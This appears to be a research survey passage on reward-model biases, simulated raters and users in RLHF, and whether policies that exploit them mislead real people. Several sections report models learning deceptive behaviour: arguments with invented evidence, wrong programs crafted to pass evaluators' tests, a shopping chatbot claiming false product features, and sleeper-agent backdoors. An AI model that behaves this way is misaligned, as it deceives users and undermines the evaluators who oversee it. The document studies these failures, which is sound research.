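Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy further stops helping unless the number of comparisons grows too, and it must grow exponentially to keep up. The same form held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, but they used Bradley–Terry noise, which never favors the worse answer. Their law says nothing about a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer.

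Lambert describes another way to check for overoptimization without new human labels. Developers split a preference dataset in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize the policy against one model and score it with the other. The second model's scores can reveal errors that the first learned by chance from its half of the data. But if the same raters labelled both halves, both models will have learned the raters' shared biases, and the check cannot reveal them.

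### The same flaw shown to people and models

A more direct way to compare biases is to put a flaw into an answer and see whether people and models prefer the result. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions and vagueness. For each feature, they used GPT-4o to produce two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. They had the model rewrite the plain version too, so that traces of rewriting wouldn't give the flawed one away. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

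Four reward models, all trained on one collection of preference data, and three language-model judges evaluated the same pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favored far more than people did, and about 15% for lists, where the models' strong preference resembled people's. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

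The flattery results also show that raters can be equally biased and still disagree. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, or slightly less, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Two raters who each chose flattery half the time, independently, would disagree on 50%. The reward models and the people therefore often favored flattery on different pairs, and a policy trained on these reward models could learn to flatter in exactly the cases where people dislike it. *AlpacaFarm*'s figures for length and lists are also averages, so they don't rule out the same problem.

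Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of the problem to small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, humans chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models turn these slight preferences into strong ones.

Some of that amplification comes from counting how often the reward model scores the jargon-filled answer higher. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference exactly would give jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. It would then score the jargon-filled answer higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, even though its bonus accurately reflected the human choices. A policy's incentive to use jargon depends on the size of the bonus, which this count doesn't measure.

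This can't explain the whole gap, because people also slightly disfavored flaws that the reward model favored. The presence of a planted flaw had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Further training on examples in which the flawed answer loses reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. It helped most with vagueness and jargon, but slightly increased disagreement over lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favored more than people did. A correction that assumes the model is always more biased than people can therefore make it match them less well.

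A smaller comparison also found stronger biases in models than in people. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two people and five language models compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with headings or lists. The people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of the models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With only 60 human judgments, people's true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 70%, so the comparison is convincing only for the models that chose formatted answers most often.

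Soumik also measured biases on a larger set of pairs, without human raters. All five models showed almost no preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that Dubois and colleagues had to correct for in 2023. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer one, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. A researcher who replaces human raters with one of these models therefore also chooses a length bias, perhaps without knowing its direction.

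In most of these comparisons, models had stronger biases than people. If a policy learns to flatter a language-model judge, the experiment may overstate how much flattery people would have rewarded. But people are not always harder to sway. In the ChatGPT comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, the human raters, not the model judges, ranked a wordy small model first.

### Tests for replacing a human rater

Researchers have also developed formal tests of whether a model can take a rater's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a small set of items that at least three people have labelled. They set one person aside and check, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both. If ρ is the share of items on which each does at least as well as the other, the model beats that person when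 the data show, at the usual level of significance, that

$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human work, and was 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. The researchers repeat the comparison for each human rater, correct for the number of comparisons, and let the model replace the raters if it beats at least half of them.

They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot conversations, much as raters do in RLHF. GPT-4o matched the majority of the experts on 68% of those items, and pairs of experts agreed with each other on 66%. So a high rate of agreement was not enough to pass, though this dataset had only 120 items.

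Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with distinct categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. Such a judge suits someone who wants good labels, but *AlpacaFarm*'s noisy pool was built to reproduce human inconsistency. Randomly flipping a model's answers would make it less likely to pass the test, even if the flips made it as inconsistent as a real person.

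A newer test works when different people have labelled different items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw three human labels per item, swap one for the model's label and measure how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth, after allowing for chance. They ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

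The outcome depended heavily on the task. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, chance-corrected agreement between humans was 0.28, and swapping in a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. On a dataset about persuasiveness, the same swap lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06, and no model passed. This matters for research on exploitation because a simulator that mispredicts what people find persuasive may reward different tricks from those that work on people.

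Human annotators agreed so little about generated images, video and speech, with agreement between 0.01 and 0.12 in those preference datasets, that there was hardly any shared judgment to reproduce. In simulations, even a random annotator began to pass the test when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass overall but fail for some groups of people. Four models passed on a dataset of judgments about chatbot safety when the test used all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B succeeded, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Of the 71 passes, 49 came from models that increased agreement, which helps produce clean labels but does not reproduce human variability. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test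 that also fails a model for making the labels too consistent, but they have tried it only in simulations.

A model can pass either test without making the same mistakes as people. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, models more accurate than the human annotators passed 98% of the time with 200 items. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A model that always detects false statements in confident answers could therefore pass as a replacement for raters who often miss them. A policy trained on that model's judgments would not be rewarded for the confident tone that misleads those raters.

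## Do models trained on an imitation of human judgment go on to mislead real people?

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy that exploits an artificial rater also fools people. Training left their models no better at the tasks, but people accepted many more of the models' mistakes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and argued that faults in the training setup had caused much of the effect. Their criticism is strong for one of the two tasks but mostly untested for the other.

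### From an artificial reward to human evaluators

Wen and colleagues could check the answers in both tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, from the APPS collection, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder.

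For reading, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and a general one that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the reward was the rule of approving any program that passes the two easiest tests.

People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students but dropped those who cheated, were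 careless or agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than average.

The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
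| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 22 percentage points more often and right answers about 10 points less often, a pattern that greater leniency alone would not explain.

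The increase in errors affected 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading experiments and nine of the ten in programming, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain it. The average increase was statistically significant in all three experiments, though only just for programming (*p* = 0.049). The evaluators did not put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

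Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the models' mistakes more convincing.

After training, the reading models wrote better arguments for wrong answers. Their earlier arguments often included irrelevant, made-up evidence or switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The later ones were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more plausible. One answer about academic publishing included invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to believe the answer.

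### A script modelled on people's habits

The programming result bears most directly on scripted annotators, because a fixed two-test rule supplied the entire reward. People's verdicts on the programs correlated more strongly with the rule's verdicts (0.59) than with whether the programs worked (0.49). They correlated with the rule's verdicts nearly as strongly as with each other (0.63).

The correlation is weak evidence about exploitation. A program that fails on easy inputs will usually fail the rule and be easy for a person to reject. Such programs raise the correlation, but they don't show how people treat programs that work on easy inputs and fail on hard ones.

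Wen and colleagues describe wrong programs from the trained model that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. The rule that imitated human judgment in training and the human evaluators both accepted programs that worked on a few simple inputs, so a model that exploited the rule also fooled the evaluators.

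The trained model's mistakes were not always smaller than its predecessor's. Wen and colleagues show four pairs of wrong programs, one from each model, with the share of the full test set that each passed. The trained model's program passed more tests in two pairs and fewer in the other two. In one pair it passed 26.8% and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests.

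Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. But the two-test rule did not reward obscure code, so exploiting the rule can't directly explain this change.

### Deliberate and unintended deception

Earlier researchers had mostly studied models that they deliberately made misleading, by instructing them to deceive, training them on malicious examples or giving them a reward designed for exploitation. Wen and colleagues call the result intended sophistry, and contrast it with the unintended sophistry that they say arises from ordinary training. Planting a bias is also a deliberate method. If induced deception differs from deception that emerges by accident, a defence that works in a planted-bias experiment might fail on a commercial model.

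Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that a probe could detect its bad behaviour with a score of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues used a more flexible probe and searched for its best settings. It worked on the sleeper agent but did little or no better than chance on their own trained model.

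This is a good reason to test detectors on more than planted deception. It is weaker evidence that the trained model was deceptive in any strong sense. A sleeper agent has two modes, and a probe can detect the switch between them. But a model that writes a wrong program because it can't write a correct one may have no second mode to detect. Its program can mislead people even if nothing inside the model represents the program as wrong.

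### Missing stories

Chandna and colleagues had planned to extend the reading experiment to feedback from AI systems. They began by rerunning the original code with the general reward model, and reproduced the main pattern in training, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model that Wen and colleagues had started from chose B on 88.5% of questions.

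The cause seemed to be that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that they lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so its judgment is reasonable evidence that the policy could only guess on most questions.

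The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded and could not detect made-up quotations. The policy could not find the right answer to most questions, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so sounding better was almost the only way to gain reward.

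Readers of the original paper could hardly have known this. Its table of training data lists no passage among the reward models' inputs, but it also lists none among the policy's inputs, even though the policy did receive the start of each story.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 can't process such long inputs, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it went from about 52% to about 50%. This is close to the opposite of the original result, although some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since some responses early in training were cut off before they reached an answer.

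### The ablation

The repair changed the model, the prompts and the stories at once. To separate these effects, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change and keeps the rest. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the pattern they call reward hacking had disappeared even without the changes to the stories.

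They conclude that the original finding was fragile, because it did not recur with a different model and modestly different prompts. They did not test which change mattered. The ablation also counts against their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. When they removed the text again, the pattern did not return, so the older model or the older prompts must have contributed.

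The paper's definition of reward hacking makes the ablation look more decisive than it is. It requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises, and in the original experiment accuracy fell by only about two points, on a task where guessing scores 50%. But a policy can exploit a rater without getting worse at its task, as it would have in the ablation if the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance.

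### The reply

In a written response to the critique, Wen and colleagues said the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They considered any deception of people unintended because, in their view, the reward models' flaws were different enough from people's. They also described the experiment as a model organism, a system built to have a problem so that researchers can study it, and accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

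The argument about time has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of it in three minutes. But a person can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Wen and colleagues also pointed to earlier studies that withheld the passage from judges. Chandna and colleagues reply that in the study the reward was based on, judges had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

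Shortening the policy's own input is much harder to defend, since it doesn't imitate any human weakness and prevents the policy from earning reward honestly. A company might make the same mistake, but it would have a strong reason to fix it, because the resulting model can't do its job.

It seems more useful to ask whether a rater like this could plausibly supply the reward for a real model than to argue over whether its flaws were intended. Wen and colleagues chose the programming rule's flaw on purpose, but they based it on what their evaluators did. The reading setup is less realistic, whether or not anyone intended its faults.

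### What the critique leaves standing

The human results for reading still hold for the models that people judged. Those models had learned to score well with a reward model that had no access to the story, and their arguments then misled people who had the story. A persuasive style can therefore transfer from an artificial rater to people with more information, but the results no longer support the claim that standard training produces such a style.

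Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how people would have judged the repaired model. They argue that a rise in accuracy is reassuring because a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But accuracy doesn't measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers are, and those can become more persuasive even as accuracy rises.

The gain in accuracy could still outweigh the added persuasiveness. The repaired model was wrong 28% of the time. If people accepted 70% of its wrong answers, as they did with the original trained model, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. Before training, the model was wrong 51% of the time, and if people accepted 47% of those wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on about 24% of all questions. The repaired model would then mislead people slightly less often overall, though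 each of its wrong answers would be more likely to mislead them.

The critique affects the programming result much less. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the experiment's code had also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have favored dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. It is less likely to explain why wrong programs passed people's simple tests, since the reward itself encouraged programs that worked on simple inputs. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if shortened inputs explained most of the programming effect.

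The programming result is therefore the better evidence that a model that learns to exploit a scripted annotator can also mislead people, though it depends on ten students and one small model.

Repeated training runs would help, because how a model presents its failures can vary by chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. A program checked the answers exactly, so there was no biased rater to exploit. The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. With the random seed fixed, changing only the order of some rounding operations moved this share from 19% to 85%. In 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of failures falsely presented as successes ranged from 2% to 59%.

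Feng and colleagues suggest that behaviour drifts in this way when the reward hardly constrains it. In the programming task, for example, the two-test rule did not take readability into account. A difference in the readability of one model's code before and after training could be partly chance. Adding evaluators would not solve this problem, because they would all be judging the same trained model.

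In Feng and colleagues' main setup, a penalty for moving away from the starting model roughly halved the variation in how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model admitted failure. The variation was also smaller in separate runs with a version of PPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues' runs may therefore have been more stable than most in the arithmetic experiment. Their comparison with models trained on the true reward also helps, but reliable evidence would need several runs with each reward. The same applies to Chandna and colleagues, who had enough computing power for only one run at a time, each lasting about three days.

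### Later tests with better-informed models

No one appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human evaluation with its faults fixed, but later experiments show that exploitation can occur when the policy has all the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Both models saw the whole problem, and the judge could read the full written solution.

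Accuracy on new problems peaked at 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. When the model trained on exact answer checks instead, accuracy reached 77%. Kenton and colleagues used no human raters, so their experiment can't show whether the solutions that fooled the judge would also fool people. But it suggests caution about the repaired reading experiment, because a policy can improve at first and exploit its judge later. Higher accuracy at the end of a run therefore doesn't rule out exploitation with more training.

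The closest later test with people is in *RLHS*, where Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A larger language model played the shopper, who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, so it could always give honest advice, which avoids the main fault in the reading experiment. The shopper couldn't see the features, but this was realistic, because real customers also ask for advice about things they don't know.

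One version of the chatbot trained on ratings that the simulated shopper gave right after the conversation. These ratings rose during training while the shopper's actual benefit fell, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Another version trained on ratings given after the shopper learned how the purchase turned out.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half of them to each version. They measured true utility on a scale where the cheapest suitable product scores 1, a more expensive suitable one scores less, buying nothing scores 0 and an unsuitable product scores −1.

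| Measure in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were equally satisfied with both chatbots. But those advised by the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Advice that had earned high ratings by misleading a simulated shopper also misled real people, who noticed the problem only when they learned what they had bought.

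*RLHS* is stronger evidence of transfer than the reading experiment, but its participants shopped to meet requirements set by the researchers, chose from a short list of questions and read replies prepared in advance. The human study also compared two trained chatbots and included no untrained one, so only the simulations show that training on immediate ratings made the advice worse than it was before training.

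*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar change in a model's language. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. These counts don't show how many people would have believed the misleading language.

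The simulated shopper and the human participants in *RLHS* could both be misled because neither could see the products' features, so the shopper did not need to share the participants' tastes. Researchers can reproduce this ignorance in a simulated rater much more easily than they can reproduce a person's taste in arguments, since they only have to withhold the same information.

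## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Most experiments with simulated users depend more on those users resembling people than *RLHS* did. *AlpacaFarm*'s annotators only had to judge finished answers, whereas a simulated user also decides what to mention, when to object and when to stop, and these decisions affect what the policy learns. Three studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people, but they use different standards of realism and partly disagree about which simulators are realistic.

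### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle airline and retail requests, such as bookings and returns. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a rule checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

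They summarize each simulator's realism in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four *D* scores cover communication style, how customers give out information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of messages that are polite. If a measure has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

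$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, across five levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Eval is lower the more the simulator's ratings of the agent differ from people's ratings of the same conversations.

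Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o, with 71.2, is typical of the ways in which simulators differed from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

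In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote complete, courteous sentences and finished in three. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people did when a conversation went badly.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperative simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but the benchmark's rule may account for some of the gap. People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed under the rule, or about a quarter of all their conversations. Some may have accepted a reasonable outcome that differed from the one in the database. A simulator that follows its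 instructions closely would do this less often.

Simulators were also too positive about the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale of willingness to use it again. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not fix this. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work.

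The behavioural scores rely on word lists that can misclassify a message. They also compare averages, so a simulator that is mildly impatient in every conversation could match a population in which a few people are furious and the rest are calm. This difference matters for exploitation because a policy may be able to recognise the unusual users.

### The range of behaviour

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of real and simulated user behavior. The study used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from a public chatbot. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant.

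Another language model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including their requests, responses, background information and style. It also classified what each message does, such as informing or confirming, under two standard schemes. Mehri and colleagues converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. People picked out the odd one 87% of the time.

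If *P*(*c*) is the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones, two divergences measure different failures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(real ‖ simulated) is large when the simulator misses common human behaviour. For example, a cluster with 10% of real users and 1% of simulated ones adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. The reverse divergence, KL(simulated ‖ real), is large when the simulator often does things that people rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it reflects both failures. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

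| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

UserLM-8b may look more realistic than it is because its training data overlap with the test conversations. The gap between the other simulators and real users may be somewhat exaggerated, because the real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT while the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using.

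For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, Mehri and colleagues examined the words that distinguished the clusters the simulator captured, missed or generated without a real counterpart. It reproduced problem-solving behaviour, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. It missed terse, businesslike users who issue commands, and generated enthusiastic ones who greet the assistant, thank it repeatedly and say goodbye. This fits the excessive politeness that Zhou and colleagues found in a different setting.

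The two studies ranked individual simulators differently, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and HumanLM-opinion were the two most realistic on coding, but Zhou and colleagues ranked them 27th and 31st out of 31. Playing a customer with a detailed brief requires following instructions closely, which models trained to imitate people did badly. Researchers therefore have to check a simulator's realism on the task they plan to use it for.

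### Training against different simulators

Neither study trained a policy. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy, changing only the simulator between training runs. Two language-model judges supplied the reward by scoring each conversation from 0 to 10, so the simulated user influenced the policy through what it wrote, not by rating it.

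One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to role-play a user with a given goal. Another was the same model further trained on the user turns of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, each person saw replies from two policies side by side and chose the better reply.

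People preferred the policy trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained model 51% of the time (95% confidence interval: 46% to 55%). They preferred the policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained model 58% of the time (54% to 62%), and to the role-playing simulator's policy 57% of the time. These intervals cover variation between participants but not between training runs, and each simulator trained only one policy of this size.

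Another difference is that the fine-tuned simulator always started conversations with a real user's message, while the role-playing one made up its own. Suh and colleagues tested intermediate versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Other language models checked the replies against a list of requirements. The next table gives these results. It also gives the training judges' scores, rescaled to 100, for each policy's conversations with the simulator it trained with and with a new one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations.

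| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained model on WildBench | Score with its own simulator | Score with the new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real first message | 59.9% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| The same, with varied personas | 61.3% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The personas, which included an impatient user and one who made many typing errors, helped little once the first message was real. The policy trained with personas won 51% of the time against the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. The policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60% of the time against the one trained with a role-playing simulator that had real first messages, so its advantage did not come only from realistic openings.

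A larger role-playing model did not help either. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter one changed the win rate over the untrained model from 61% to 63%, again within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators, the same increase in size raised the win rate from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates its human data more accurately. In a small test of customer-service agents, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from a larger role-playing simulator. Either of the two sizes tested could train the better agent, depending on the simulated user in the final test and on when training stopped.

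Suh and colleagues also trained a policy without a simulator, by rewarding single replies to real conversations. On WildBench, it matched the policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator and beat every policy trained with a role-playing simulator. WildBench favors this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations, but the result suggests that training with an unrealistic simulated user can be worse than training without one.

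### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

The last two columns of the table show opposite trends, and the policy that scored highest in its own training environment scored lowest with the new simulator. Scores with different simulators aren't strictly comparable, since cooperative users make it easier to score well. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator also scored highest with each of the role-playing simulators, though it hadn't trained with any of them. Its advantage over a policy trained with a role-playing simulator grew during conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same during conversations with a role-playing one.

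Changing the simulator therefore exposed a weakness that the usual test, which uses the same simulator for training and evaluation, would have missed. But even with the new simulator, the policy trained by plain role-playing scored higher than the untrained model (73.0 vs. 61.1), while people saw no difference between the two. The writing tasks may explain this. The judges may also explain it, because they had supplied the reward in training, and a policy that has learned to score well with a judge will keep that advantage when only the user changes.

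Several simulators may also share the same blind spot. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, 30% of simulator pairs had a divergence below 0.10, much lower than the divergence between any simulator and real users. Success with three similar simulators is hardly more informative than success with one. Mixing simulators with different habits sometimes narrowed the gap to real users, but the best pair narrowed it only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding.

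### Consequences for exploitation experiments

These three studies measured realism and helpfulness, not exploitation, so any conclusion about exploitation experiments is an inference. One such conclusion is that a strategy learned against a predictable, agreeable simulator may fail on people. If a simulated user always thanks the policy and ends the conversation after a confident summary, the policy can learn to give confident summaries early, which would not satisfy an impatient customer who still has no refund.

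*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar result from training agents to use tools. When the simulated user almost always gave the same reply in the same situation, the training reward stayed high while the agent's ability to do the task declined. With a more random simulator, performance did not decline. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a related problem: if a simulator agrees with a model's errors, the policy can seek approval instead of completing the task. Generous ratings alone are less of a concern, as long as the simulator is equally generous to every answer.

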